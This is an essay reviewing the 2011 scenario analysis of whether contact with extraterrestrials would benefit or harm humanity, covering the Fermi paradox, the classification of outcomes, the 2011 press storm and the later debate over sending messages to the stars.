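# Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Help or Harm Humanity? The 2011 Scenario Analysis and the Debate Around It

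## What people expected of contact before 2011

Since 1959, when two physicists first proposed listening for radio signals from other stars, scientists have discussed whether contact with extraterrestrials would help or harm humanity. Novelists took up the question earlier, at the latest in 1898, when H. G. Wells published *The War of the Worlds*. Nobody has observed an extraterrestrial, so every answer relies on reasoning about beings that may not exist and whose values nobody knows. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) tried to collect the possible outcomes and sort them into beneficial, neutral and harmful. They complained that most earlier writers had picked a single outcome, usually the one they hoped for or feared, and reasoned as if it were the only one.

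An extraterrestrial intelligence, or ETI, is any intelligent civilization that did not originate on Earth. Baum and colleagues define contact as any way in which ETI affects humanity, so an astronomer who picks up a faint signal from a distant planet has made contact, even if nobody ever replies. In the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), researchers listen and look for signs of ETI but do not send signals. Messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence (METI) means deliberately sending signals in the hope that ETI will receive them; *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate* (2011) gives "Active SETI" as another name for it. For about a century, Earth has also given off leakage radiation, the radio waves that escape into space from broadcasting, radar and other ordinary uses. A civilization fifty light-years away could already have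 picked up old television programmes, and humanity would not find out until at least fifty years after it did.

The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the puzzle that ETI should be widespread by some estimates, yet nobody has seen any. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote a calculation that Michael Hart published in 1975. In his scenario, humanity sends expeditions to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later sends out its own. If nobody pauses between trips, the frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light and crosses most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Other estimates range from 1 to 100 million years, still much less than the roughly 10 billion years the galaxy's disk has existed, so ETI should have reached Earth long ago. Possible explanations are that intelligence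 is very rare, that ETI are present but hiding (the "zoo hypothesis", in which they treat Earth as a wildlife preserve), or that something stops civilizations from spreading.

### Hopes and fears

The argument became practical on 16 November 1974, when astronomers at the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico sent a message to the stars to celebrate an upgrade of their radio telescope. The message consisted of 1,679 bits in 73 lines of 23, according to Astronomy's *Nov. 16, 1974* (2025), and took nearly three minutes to send. Since 73 and 23 are both prime, a recipient can arrange the bits in a rectangle in only two ways, one of which gives a picture that includes a rough human figure and the double helix of DNA. Frank Drake, a pioneer of SETI, led the team that composed it, which included Carl Sagan. They aimed it at Messier 13, a star cluster that Rosa-Aquino (2024) puts at some 25,000 light-years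 away, so no reply could arrive for about 50,000 years. *The Arecibo Message, an attempt to communicate with extraterrestrials* quotes the Cornell astronomer Donald Campbell calling it "strictly a symbolic event".

Martin Ryle, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a Nobel laureate, warned that creatures out there might be "malevolent or hungry", as quoted in daviddarling.info's *opposition to CETI*. In February 1968, while Cambridge radio astronomers were trying to explain the first pulsar signals, Ryle had written to a colleague that intelligent beings were one of two plausible sources, though one that could perhaps be discounted. *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars* (2013) includes that letter. It also reports that neither Ryle's archive nor the International Astronomical Union's contains a letter from Ryle asking the Union to condemn messages like Arecibo's, though many accounts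 say Ryle made that request. Bernard Lovell of the Jodrell Bank observatory did write privately to the Union in 1976 about malevolent aliens.

Drake answered Ryle that it was "too late to worry about giving ourselves away", because television and military radar did so every day. Drake added that hostile tribes destroy themselves with their own weapons before they learn to travel between stars. In his speech at the Arecibo ceremony, which Scientific American's *Reflecting on the Arecibo Message* replays, Drake said that with the new transmitter Earth was now "exceedingly visible", which fits a little awkwardly with his argument that Earth was already giving itself away. His claim about hostile tribes generalizes from humanity alone, which has so far neither destroyed itself nor travelled to another star.

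Sagan held a similar hope. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Sagan (1982) and 68 co-signatories petitioned for an international search with existing radio telescopes, at a few million dollars a year. Sagan wrote that the results would be profound whether or not the search found anyone. The following year, Sagan and William Newman argued that aggressive civilizations tend to destroy themselves, which leaves mostly peaceful ones to explore the galaxy. They imagined a "Codex Galactica" from which young societies might learn how to behave. To the worry that visitors might eat people, Sagan replied that human amino acids would almost certainly not suit them, and that they could synthesize food at home with a fraction of the energy needed for the journey. Baum (2016), in *The Ethics of Outer Space*, calls this kind of story the "seek to help" narrative. But in a 1966 book with the Soviet astronomer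 Iosif Shklovskii, Sagan had allowed that an ETI might want to be the only power in the galaxy and remove whatever got in its way.

The "seek to harm" narrative is most closely associated with Jared Diamond, a geographer who has written about encounters between human societies. In a 1999 article in the *New York Times Magazine*, Diamond asked what people had done when they discovered unfamiliar humans, or chimpanzees and gorillas, and warned that "the extraterrestrials might proceed to kill, infect, dissect, conquer, displace or enslave us". Diamond considered astronomers who were preparing new transmissions "naïve, even dangerous". An earlier book, *The Third Chimpanzee*, had likened the Arecibo astronomers to Atahualpa, the last Inca emperor, who described the wealth of his capital to his Spanish captors and gave them guides for the journey. The many conquests in human history are real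 evidence, but only about one species, so they bear on ETI only as far as ETI resemble humans.

Stephen Hawking made the same comparison to a much larger audience in a Discovery Channel documentary in April 2010. Hawking said that if aliens visit, "the outcome would be much as when Columbus landed in America", which had not gone well for the Native Americans. Heussner (2010), in *Stephen Hawking*, reported the remark for ABC News the day after the broadcast. National Geographic's *Stephen Hawking* (2018) quotes another line from the series, about advanced aliens who "would perhaps become nomads", conquering whatever planets they could reach, and reports that Hawking repeated the Columbus comparison in 2016. Heussner asked Jill Tarter, who directed SETI research at the SETI Institute, about the warning. Tarter said that Hawking's opinion carried no special authority on this subject and that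 "we don't know the answer."

After the Arecibo message was sent, the American diplomat Michael Michaud suggested that it had political as well as scientific consequences and proposed a public discussion of the benefits and risks. His 2007 book, *Contact with Alien Civilizations*, is the only earlier broad synthesis that Baum and colleagues knew of.

Hopeful or fearful, these writers mostly assumed that ETI would be far stronger than humanity, since human technology is so young. If so, the outcome depends on what ETI needs and what it values. Earlier papers by the 2011 paper's team had already made an argument about each.

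### Would they need what Earth has?

The Sustainability Solution is the proposal that nobody has seen ETI because no civilization can sustain rapid exponential expansion across a galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that exponentially growing consumption must eventually exceed supply, because Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate. Human populations that expanded in this way often collapsed, they argue, and their leading example is Easter Island, though many archaeologists now dispute that account of the island's history. Other human populations, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, show that intelligent beings need not expand exponentially. If ETI face similar limits, the lack of observed ETI rules out only civilizations that sustained rapid growth. Slow-growing civilizations may exist, and so may the remnants of fast-growing ones that collapsed.

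They do not present this as proof. A probe between one and ten metres across could sit unnoticed in the asteroid belt, so it is uncertain whether a fast-growing civilization has already reached the solar system. They also grant that exponential growth may be sustainable, even if no galactic civilization has managed it.

The 2011 paper extends this argument to contact. If fast-growing civilizations do not last, any ETI that humanity meets is likely to be old and to have learned to live sustainably. Human groups that live this way tend to protect their ecosystems and have less need to expand for resources. Such an ETI would have little use for Earth's resources and would be less likely to attack Earth for them. Baum and colleagues name two exceptions. A civilization might collapse, recover and start expanding again, or it might be "maximally expansive", spreading as fast as it sustainably can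 and consuming whatever lies in its path. The second is a large exception because it means a sustainable civilization could still be dangerous.

The spread that Hart described is also much slower than exponential growth in the long run, because a frontier that moves at constant speed encloses a volume that grows at most with the cube of time. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) discusses a civilization that grows exponentially only at its frontier and levels off behind it, wherever resources run short. Such a civilization could stay within every local limit and still cross the galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum do write of "exponential or other faster-growth", so they need the wider claim that spreading quickly is itself unsustainable, and Easter Island is weak evidence for that. The claim also has to hold for practically every civilization.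 If the limits stop only some of them before they set out, the rest are enough to restore the paradox.

A more basic objection is that an empty sky does not rule out an approaching civilization, because a fast-expanding one would be invisible for nearly all of its approach. Suppose a civilization starts *D* light-years away and expands at a fraction *v* of the speed of light. Light from its beginnings reaches Earth after *D* years and its frontier after *D*/*v* years, so the warning time is *D*(1/*v* − 1) years. At a distance of 1,000 light-years, the warning time is 9,000 years if the frontier moves at a tenth of lightspeed, 111 years at nine tenths, and about ten years at 99 per cent.

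*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) builds this into a model of "grabby" civilizations. These appear at random places, expand at a common speed, visibly change the space they occupy and stop only where they meet one another. No civilization like humanity's arises inside their territory. This produces a selection effect, because a fast expander has already reached most of the places from which it could have been seen coming, and no observers arise there. If the speed exceeds roughly three quarters of lightspeed, observers like us are more likely than not to see no grabby civilizations. On the paper's estimates, they already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, even though our sky looks empty.

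This means that the silence fits a universe full of successful expanders about as well as one in which expansion always fails. It does not show that grabby civilizations exist, because Hanson and colleagues assume that sustained expansion is possible and then infer its high speed partly from the fact that nobody sees it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that silence means expansion fails. If machines can expand without visibly changing what they occupy, the absence of a visible frontier is poor evidence that nothing is spreading.

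Whether or not growth is sustainable, a fast-expanding civilization will probably not arrive in the next few centuries. A frontier moving at nine tenths of lightspeed would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light-years in about 110,000 years. That is a tiny fraction of the galaxy's history, so it would be a strange coincidence if one were on its way now. Hanson and colleagues themselves estimate that a meeting is some 200 million to 2 billion years away.

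The two accounts differ on how many neighbours to expect. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, if quiet civilizations sometimes turn grabby, the chance of that happening must be below about one in 10,000 before we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in this galaxy. Nobody has measured that chance, but the Sustainability Solution in effect sets it near zero, which allows for many slow, peaceable neighbours.

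### What would they value?

A civilization that does not need Earth's resources might still have reasons to interfere. In *Universalist Ethics in Extraterrestrial Encounter* (2010), Baum argued that the outcome of an encounter may depend on the two civilizations' ethics as well as their power to destroy each other. The argument relies on the concept of intrinsic value, the value something has for its own sake. Something has instrumental value if it helps bring about intrinsic value, as medicine does if health is intrinsically valuable.

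A selfish ETI places intrinsic value only on itself. Much human ethics is selfish in this sense, since it counts only human lives or human happiness, however generous people are to one another. A universalist ETI values something, such as life or happiness, equally wherever it occurs. (Baum later preferred the word "egalitarian".)

Baum argues that a selfish ETI would not necessarily harm humanity, nor would a universalist one necessarily help. A selfish ETI might leave humans in peace because it enjoys watching them, as people enjoy watching animals in a zoo. A universalist ETI that values flourishing ecosystems might decide to remove humanity because of what humans have done to Earth's, without bearing a grudge or putting its own interests first.

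The same reasoning could lead a civilization to destroy itself. If humanity values happiness and learns that the ETI is far better at being happy, while the ETI values ecosystems and learns that humanity is better at keeping them healthy, each would have a reason to destroy itself to make room for the other. The two might even race to be first. Baum grants that this may sound absurd but defends it as sacrifice for the greater good. The conclusion applies only to civilizations that try to maximize what they value and accept no limits on how they do it. A universalist ETI that refused to kill, whatever the gain, would leave humanity alone.

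## The 2011 paper and its classification of outcomes

Baum and colleagues gathered scenarios from fifty years of scientific writing and from novels and films, and sorted them into the three categories by their effect on humanity, whatever the aliens' motives. They used scenario analysis, which means considering many possible outcomes in order to prepare for them, without assigning probabilities. The harmful category has the most scenarios, but Baum and colleagues warn that this does not make harm the most likely outcome.

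The 2011 paper describes the purpose of its scenario analysis as "training our minds". The idea is that someone who has thought through many ways contact might go should recognize the pattern of a real encounter, even if every detail differs. The paper offers no evidence that this works. Its claim that any amount of such analysis makes a good outcome more likely is too strong, because a person who has rehearsed the wrong patterns may see them where they don't exist. A long and varied list of scenarios reduces that risk somewhat.

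### Why ETI would probably be more advanced

Humanity has had radio for about a century, a tiny part of Earth's history, so any ETI that exists now has probably had its technology for much longer. Baum and colleagues add that even a younger ETI would have to be ahead of humanity to reach us, since we can neither travel between stars nor hold a conversation over interstellar distances. They conclude that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight and that contact would go the way the ETI wanted.

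Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, turned the point about age into a model. They assume that the lifetimes of technological civilizations follow an exponential distribution with mean *τ*, so short lifetimes are common and long ones rare, and that our chance of detecting a civilization is proportional to its lifetime. They compare this to an old forest, where trees that reach 1,000 years might be 1 per cent of all the trees that ever grow but 10 per cent of those standing on a given day.

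Weighting by lifetime doubles the mean lifetime of the civilizations we detect, from *τ* to 2*τ*. We would detect each one at a random point in its life, so its mean age at detection is *τ*. If humanity's technology has age *A*, the chance that the detected civilization is older is exp(−*A*/*τ*), which exceeds one half once *τ* is more than about 1.4 times *A*. Nobody knows *τ*, so Kipping and colleagues average over its possible values up to some maximum. The other civilization is then more likely than not to be older if that maximum is more than about 2.7 times *A*. This threshold is less than 400 years if we count humanity's age from its first radio transmissions. The result reverses only if civilizations become so hard to detect as they age that long-lived ones are less likely to be noticed over their whole lives than short-lived ones.

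An older civilization may not be vastly stronger than a younger one. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, suggests that technology levels off, with no further leaps comparable to electricity. Nearly all civilizations would then reach the same level, somewhat above humanity's and without faster-than-light travel. Corbet's evidence includes a decline in how disruptive papers and patents are and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979, but these trends cover only a few decades of one species' history. Even if Corbet is right, the 2011 argument still holds, because it depends only on ETI being more advanced than humanity.

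The argument has a gap when contact means only detection. In *Earth Detecting Earth*, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated how far away existing or soon-to-be-built instruments could detect Earth's own technology. They could detect mobile-phone networks from 4 light-years away, just short of the nearest star. They could detect planetary radar, the powerful beams astronomers bounce off asteroids and planets, from 12,000 light-years away. So humanity could discover a civilization no more advanced than our own if one of that civilization's radar beams happened to cross Earth. The civilization might not know we exist, in which case its wishes would have very little effect on the outcome.

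### Beneficial and neutral contact

The mildest beneficial outcome is that humanity detects ETI and nothing more happens. Baum and colleagues count this as a benefit because it would settle whether we are alone. The news might distress people whose religion or worldview gives humanity a unique place in the universe. Baum and colleagues answer that the existence of ETI would already have made such beliefs false, so any harm would have happened before the detection. This answer is somewhat hasty, because the classification covers effects on people, and the news is what would upset them.

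Baum and colleagues worry more that people would fight over how to interpret the discovery or reply to it. Wisian and Traphagan later argued that a successful detection could destabilize relations between states. According to *SETI in 2022* (2024), Wright and colleagues replied that this fear depends on a "narrow and contrived contact scenario". Baum and colleagues expect detection to leave most of life as it was, perhaps like the Copernican revolution, which changed how people thought without transforming geopolitics.

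A cooperative ETI could do much more for us. Conversation would probably begin with mathematics and physics, which should be the same everywhere. It might lead to help with hunger or disease, or to advice on surviving dangerous technology. Baum and colleagues suspect that advice on social problems would apply less well to humans. They expect cooperation partly because aggressive civilizations may destroy themselves and partly because of the Sustainability Solution, but they acknowledge that evolution could also produce less cooperative survivors.

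The oddest benefit listed is a failed alien attack. A microbe might defeat the invaders, as in *The War of the Worlds*, or a second ETI might intervene, leaving humanity with a moral victory and alien machines to take apart. Baum and colleagues think this unlikely, and they leave out the losses from the war. They classify scenarios by the outcome for humanity, so contact with hostile aliens can count as beneficial.

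In the first neutral scenario, we never notice the ETI. They might hide among the asteroids, live too far away, not want to talk, or take a form we cannot recognize, just as a sea anemone doesn't notice a scuba diver. If they have no effect on us, then no contact has occurred under the paper's definition. If they are hiding to watch us, the scenario is neutral only until they decide to act.

In the other neutral scenarios, humanity notices the ETI and ends up no better or worse off. We might decode a signal and find the alien equivalent of old television shows. We might have to look after a stranded crew, as in the film *District 9*, or find that membership of a "Galactic Club" involves too much bureaucracy. Astronomers might never agree on whether a signal was real. Baum and colleagues count detection itself as a benefit, so they reason that a neutral outcome must also include a harm of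 about the same size. By that reasoning, the television scenario belongs among the benefits, because it includes no harm to offset the discovery.

They label this group "noticeable but indifferent", where "indifferent" describes humanity's view of the contact, not the aliens' attitude toward us. Aliens who do not care about us could still destroy us by accident, and that outcome belongs in the harmful category.

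### Intentional harm and the greenhouse-gas scenario

Selfish ETI might eat, enslave or attack us. Like Sagan, Baum and colleagues doubt that ETI would eat us. They also think enslavement is unlikely, because a civilization that can cross interstellar space should have machines to do its work. Other selfish motives are harder to rule out. An ETI might want converts to its beliefs or customers for its products. It might keep humans for entertainment, as people keep sea lions that can balance a ball on their noses. Baum and colleagues note that being absorbed into an alien economy could be good or bad for us, depending on how the ETI went about it.

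Universalist ETI might harm us because they could produce more of what they value without us. For example, in the paper's best-known scenario, an ETI places intrinsic value on civilizations and wants as many as possible to survive. It sees humanity expanding fast and driving other species to extinction, and infers that we may one day do the same to our neighbours in the galaxy. It would prefer us to change but doubts that we will. A growing civilization becomes harder to destroy, so if the ETI is going to strike, it should strike early. It may already have noticed us, because greenhouse gases absorb light at particular wavelengths and so alter Earth's spectrum, the mix of wavelengths that a distant telescope receives from the planet.

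The speed of light makes an early strike difficult. In December 2026, an observer 50 light-years away sees the Earth of 1976, and a weapon it launches then would arrive in 2076 at the earliest. Humanity would have had a century to develop since the time the ETI observed. For an observer *D* light-years away with a weapon that travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, the gap between the Earth it sees and the Earth its weapon reaches is *D*(1 + 1/*v*) years. At 50 light-years and a tenth of the speed of light, the gap is 550 years. To strike early, an ETI would therefore have to live nearby or already have something stationed nearby.

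It would also need very good telescopes. Sheikh and colleagues estimated how far away a six-metre space telescope, of the kind NASA is planning, could detect nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from engines and power stations. With 300 hours of observation, it could detect the gas at its 1980 peak from 5.7 light-years away, and only the Alpha Centauri system is that close. Carbon dioxide also has natural sources, so its presence alone would be weak evidence of industry. Its rate of increase would be stronger evidence, because humans release it ten times faster than one of the most rapid natural releases in Earth's recent geological history. An advanced ETI could presumably see much further than we can, so these figures do not rule the scenario out.

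It is even less certain what the ETI would conclude. Sheikh and colleagues point out that rapid atmospheric change could look like reckless industry or deliberate terraforming (engineering a planet to suit its inhabitants). The ozone layer's damage and later recovery would suggest that someone on Earth notices and fixes such problems.

A columnist in The Independent's *Tales From The Water Cooler* objected that aliens who cared about birds and polar bears would not want to wipe out a species as interesting as ours. That is a good objection if the aliens refuse to kill, but an ETI that maximizes the number of civilizations would accept the loss of one to save several. I would put more weight on a tension inside the paper. If ETI are as far ahead of us as Baum and colleagues argue, they have little to fear from us and can wait or send a warning. Baum and colleagues reply that our inferiority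 may be temporary. This is most plausible if technology levels off, as Corbet suggests, so that latecomers catch up, but then the ETI's means of attack would also be limited.

### Unintentional harm

An alien disease could be devastating because our immune systems would never have encountered anything like it. Diseases on Earth are seldom both very contagious and very lethal, since such a disease would die out after killing its hosts. A disease that evolved in other hosts would not have gone through this selection in humans. But alien biology may be so different from ours that alien germs cannot infect us. They might still infect our crops or livestock. An invasive alien species could disrupt whole ecosystems, or it could settle into an unoccupied niche and do no damage.

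Accidents could also harm us without involving biology. Visitors might crush us during an unrelated manoeuvre, much as people have destroyed the habitats of species they did not know existed. An ETI might also lose control of an artificial intelligence, a swarm of self-replicating probes or a physics experiment, and probably harm itself along with us.

Information could do harm without any visit. Humans might create a disease from an ETI's well-meant account of its own biology. Contact might also demoralize humanity, since weaker societies on Earth have often collapsed after meeting technologically stronger ones. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which over 60 per cent of respondents thought they could cope with revelations about ETI, and uses it to question the old assumption of mass panic. But how people expect to react to news is weak evidence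 of the slow effects of living beside a much stronger civilization.

Baum and colleagues also list a malicious message under unintentional harm, such as a broadcast that damages our computers or persuades us to build a dangerous device. An ETI that sends such a message intends the harm, so it belongs under intentional harm. They probably misplaced it because they divide unintentional harm into physical and informational hazards, and the message is an informational hazard. Moving it would fix the list without changing the main division by effect on humanity. That division is weak for a different reason, because each scenario has to get a single verdict. Contact might benefit some people and ruin others, or help for a century and then do harm. Baum and colleagues accept that the outcomes lie on a spectrum and that an ETI might have factions that treat us differently.

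### Can advice follow without probabilities?

Baum and colleagues make three recommendations. Messages should leave out details of human biology, which a hostile ETI could use to design a weapon, and keep to simple mathematics until we know more about the recipient. Humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, in particular by limiting greenhouse gas emissions. And anyone preparing for contact should consider the full range of outcomes.

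They also acknowledge that the analysis gives no probabilities or magnitudes for the benefits and harms, so it can't produce an estimate of overall risk, and they call for a formal risk analysis to do that. (*Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) later tried to estimate one of the missing numbers by extrapolating from human invasions.) They consider only effects on humans, and they admit that their extrapolations may be anthropocentric in ways they haven't noticed. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) raises the same problem of "projecting human experience to supposedly vastly more evolved minds".

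We can recommend an option without knowing how likely each scenario is if that option is at least as good as the alternative in every scenario. Withholding information about our biology does not meet that test. Baum and colleagues say that information about alien biology would help us prepare for alien diseases, and the same should hold in reverse, since a friendly ETI that knew our biology could avoid infecting us. The argument for withholding the details is that we can send them later but can never recall them. The drawback is delay, since each exchange takes a century at a distance of 50 light-years. I think this is a reasonable case for caution, though it assumes that the harm a hostile ETI could do with the information matters more than the harm a friendly one could use it to avoid.

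The advice on emissions is weaker. Light that has already left Earth will keep arriving whatever we do now, so a cut can influence only an ETI that has not yet decided how to act. Baum and colleagues concede that there may be much stronger reasons to cut emissions. It is also easy to find scenarios that favour opposite policies. In one of their neutral scenarios, hidden ETI will make friendly contact once humanity starts a long-term messaging programme, which is a reason to send more messages, while the hostile scenarios are reasons to send fewer. Without probabilities, we cannot tell which reason is stronger. Preparing for the full range of scenarios is the safest of the three recommendations, but someone with a limited budget would still have to decide what to prepare for first.

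### The press storm of August 2011

A couple of months after the paper came out, Haqq-Misra corrected a minor typo in the copy on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Baum writes in *Media Page* that the correction moved the paper to the top of a list of recent submissions, where Ian Sample, a science journalist at the *Guardian*, noticed it. Sample's story of 18 August described all three categories of outcome and called the greenhouse-gas scenario "highly speculative". But the headline was "Aliens may destroy humanity to protect other civilisations, say scientists", and a sub-headline that Sample did not write attributed the warning to "a report for NASA".

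NASA had not commissioned or funded the paper. Domagal-Goldman was a postdoctoral researcher there and had worked on it in his spare time. That evening the Drudge Report, an American news site, ran the story under the words "NASA REPORT". Cowing (2011) logged the aftermath in *This is How NASA Allows Others To Determine Its Public Image*, on the independent website NASA Watch. Drudge had received nearly 33 million visits in the previous 24 hours, and by morning CNET, the *Daily Mail* and others had repeated the error. At 8:09 a.m. Eastern time on 19 August, Cowing recorded that NASA had tweeted "It's not NASA research." Twenty minutes later he noted that the *Guardian* had changed its wording to "warns a report", without admitting a mistake.

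Domagal-Goldman published an explanation, which Universe Today's *No, NASA is Not Predicting We’ll be Destroyed by Aliens* quotes at length. He apologized for listing NASA Headquarters as his affiliation, called the work "just a fun paper written by a few friends" and said that Baum and Haqq-Misra had done most of it. He stood by the analysis but did not think the scenario was likely.

Not everyone picked up the correction. A week after the original story, The Washington Times (2011) announced that space aliens were liberals, described the scenario as one of the paper's "likely" ones and reported that its authors now insisted the study was a joke. According to Baum, heavy coverage lasted about a week and mostly concerned one of the paper's many scenarios. The paper was the journal's most downloaded article of 2011, according to Baum and colleagues.

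## The dispute over sending messages, 2012 to 2026

The 2011 paper called for a formal risk analysis, and two years later two of its authors helped write a framework for one in *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (Haqq-Misra, Busch and colleagues, 2013). The 2013 paper turned the three categories of outcome into a formula and applied the framework to a decision people were already making, whether to send messages into space.

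Suppose an ETI has detected a signal from Earth. Its response benefits humanity with probability p_B, harms it with probability p_H, and otherwise makes no difference. M_B is the average size of the possible benefits, a positive number, and M_H is the average size of the possible harms, a negative one. A neutral response counts as zero, so the expected value of the response is

⟨M⟩ = p_B M_B + p_H M_H

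The value of a messaging project is then

U_M = p_d ⟨M⟩ + M_M − M_C

Here p_d is the probability that an ETI detects the message. M_M is the good the project does even if nobody answers, such as getting teenagers to think about what they would say to another civilization. M_C is the cost. The probability p_d depends on how many civilizations the galaxy holds, how many of them run suitable radio telescopes, and the volume of space in which the signal can be detected, which is the only one of these factors that humans control.

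The value of the project depends heavily on M_H. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p_B is 0.3, p_H is 0.1, and the benefits average 100 units. If the harms average −200, then ⟨M⟩ = 30 − 20 = 10. If the worst possible harm is extinction instead of a lost war, and the average harm becomes −1,000, then ⟨M⟩ = 30 − 100 = −70. With p_d at 0.01, M_M at 0.5 and M_C at 0.3, the value of the project falls from 0.3 to −0.5, although the aliens are as likely to be friendly as before. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about sending, because one thinks extinction is far worse than any other loss.

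Haqq-Misra and colleagues did not assign ⟨M⟩ a numerical value, because nobody has observed an ETI from which to estimate one. They could, however, estimate how far away Earth's transmissions can be detected.

### How far the signals reach

The range of a transmission grows with the square root of PG/(Bν), where P is the transmitter's power, G is its gain (how tightly the antenna concentrates the beam), B is the bandwidth and ν is the frequency. A wider bandwidth shortens the range because the receiver picks up more noise along with the signal. Haqq-Misra and colleagues estimated ranges for a receiver with a collecting area of one square kilometre.

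| Transmission | Bandwidth | Range in light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Arecibo radar, single tone | 0.1 Hz | 200,000 |
| Evpatoria radar, single tone | 0.1 Hz | 20,000 |
| Television carrier wave | 1 Hz | 50 |
| Arecibo radar, broadband | 20 million Hz | 4.5 |
| Lone Signal messages | 60,000 Hz | 1.5 |
| Mobile phones and television, broadband | about 1 billion Hz | 0.03 |

A carrier wave is the steady tone at the centre of a television broadcast. Lone Signal was a company that planned to transmit messages from the public. A distance of 1.5 light-years is less than halfway to the nearest star. Arecibo's radar reached furthest, but it transmitted in narrow beams and for only about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Carrier waves, by contrast, sweep the whole sky around Earth every day.

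Haqq-Misra and colleagues concluded that weak messages are harmless and that such projects should continue. These messages are so much weaker than Earth's leakage radiation that they barely change the chance of detection, so U_M is essentially the educational benefits minus a small cost. This conclusion favored Lone Signal, which had funded the research and asked for its transmitter to be included, but the research also found, against Lone Signal's interest, that its messages would not reach any star.

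For powerful messages, p_d ⟨M⟩ is the largest term, and nobody knows whether it is positive or negative, so the paper gives no verdict. A sender can move from weak to powerful messages without a bigger antenna. In 1999, the 70-metre dish at Evpatoria in Crimea sent a message called Cosmic Call to stars 32 to 70 light-years away. In *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, John Billingham of the SETI Institute and the physicist James Benford calculated that an identical dish could read the message from 3 light-years away, and an array on the scale of the planned Square Kilometre Array from 19. By averaging over four hours, the same two receivers could detect the transmission, but not read it, from 108 and 648 light-years away. So even a message that is weak by volume may be the most noticeable thing Earth has sent towards its target.

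The formula also uses the same ⟨M⟩ for leakage and for messages. This assumes that an ETI would respond to a greeting as it would to stray radar signals. The main argument for sending messages is that it would respond differently.

### The case for a moratorium

Billingham and Benford wanted a moratorium on METI until an international consensus exists. They pointed out that hardly anyone objects to consulting before we reply to a detected signal, and argued that it is even more important to consult before we transmit unprompted, when we know nothing about who might be listening. They also cited the precedent of Apollo 11, whose crew NASA quarantined because nobody could rule out that they had brought back something infectious from the Moon.

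Their other argument is about money. A beacon detectable from 1,000 light-years away would cost between $1.2 billion and $6.8 billion, depending on whether it transmits in pulses or continuously. For about $2 billion, the Square Kilometre Array could search the whole galaxy for such beacons without the wait for a reply, and it would also produce useful astronomy. This is a good reason to listen first, but only if someone else is transmitting.

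In 2016 the physicist Mark Buchanan discussed the risk of sending messages in "Searching for trouble?", published in *Nature Physics*. The psychologist Douglas Vakoch, who heads METI International, replied with "In defence of METI". Gertz wrote in *Reviewing METI* (2016) that the debate had become urgent because more people had announced plans to transmit.

A small group can decide to send a message on everyone's behalf. According to Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), two scientists wrote the Cosmic Call message, about twenty people helped to send it, and the project cost around $100,000, much of it from small donations. Ukraine's space agency, alarmed by press coverage, stopped the transmission after the first star. Alexander Zaitsev, the Russian astronomer in charge of it, went to Kyiv to reassure officials, and the transmissions resumed on 30 June 1999. A review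 of the field, *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), lists among the basic objections to METI the lack of majority consent and the possibility that the consequences will arrive hundreds or thousands of years later, when the senders can no longer answer for them.

In response, Vakoch proposed peer review of messaging proposals by committees like those that already allocate time on publicly funded telescopes. But a committee of astronomers is equipped to judge whether a project makes good use of a transmitter, not whether anyone should take the risk of sending a message. Private senders with their own antennas also would not have to apply to a committee.

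### The case for sending

If every civilization listens and none transmits, nobody will hear anything. Vakoch thinks some ETI may be waiting for a younger civilization to show that it wants contact, which is a version of the zoo hypothesis. He proposes testing this by sending strong, repeated signals to the nearest stars and waiting a few decades for replies, as Atkinson reports in *This Is Why Sending Messages to Aliens Might Be a Good Idea*.

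In 2017, METI International sent prime numbers and 36 pieces of music to Luyten's Star. *Whispering At The Stars* (Benford, 2017) puts the star 12.4 light-years away, so a reply could arrive in the early 2040s. Researchers would learn much more from a reply than from silence, which would look the same whether the ETI had declined to answer, had missed the signal or did not exist.

In *Douglas Vakoch on The Promise and Perils of Contacting Extraterrestrials*, Vakoch told the political scientist Mounk that people tend to oppose METI because they overrate the risk of acting compared with doing nothing, fear losses more than they value gains, and judge by whatever images come to mind most easily. Mounk answered that caution is not a bias when everything could be lost. He said that someone with enough food should not try an unknown berry that might be poisonous, and that the hope of better lives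 does not justify risking eight billion lives that are mostly worth living. Vakoch then questioned whether most people's lives are that good and whether civilization as we know it will last. "Please help" was one of the strongest messages in a survey that asked people around the world what they would tell another civilization.

These biases exist, but Mounk's argument does not depend on them, because extinction makes M_H enormous in the formula even for someone with no bias. Vakoch's point about humanity's prospects is better than the one about bias. If humanity is already at serious risk of destroying itself, it has less to lose from contact and more to gain from advice. Weighing that gain would still require an estimate of how likely useful advice is, which nobody has.

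### Is it too late to hide?

Most defenders of METI also say that Earth has already revealed its presence, as Drake told Ryle in the 1970s. In *Are transmissions to space dangerous?* (2012), Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, used this point to argue that a ban would not keep our existence secret and would burden our descendants indefinitely. His *It's too late to worry that the aliens will find us* argues that dangerous aliens in particular would already know about us. Only a civilization close to our own level could detect a deliberate message but miss our television and radar, and it would be no threat. A more advanced one could use its own star as a gravitational lens, a natural telescope powerful enough to detect our street lamps.

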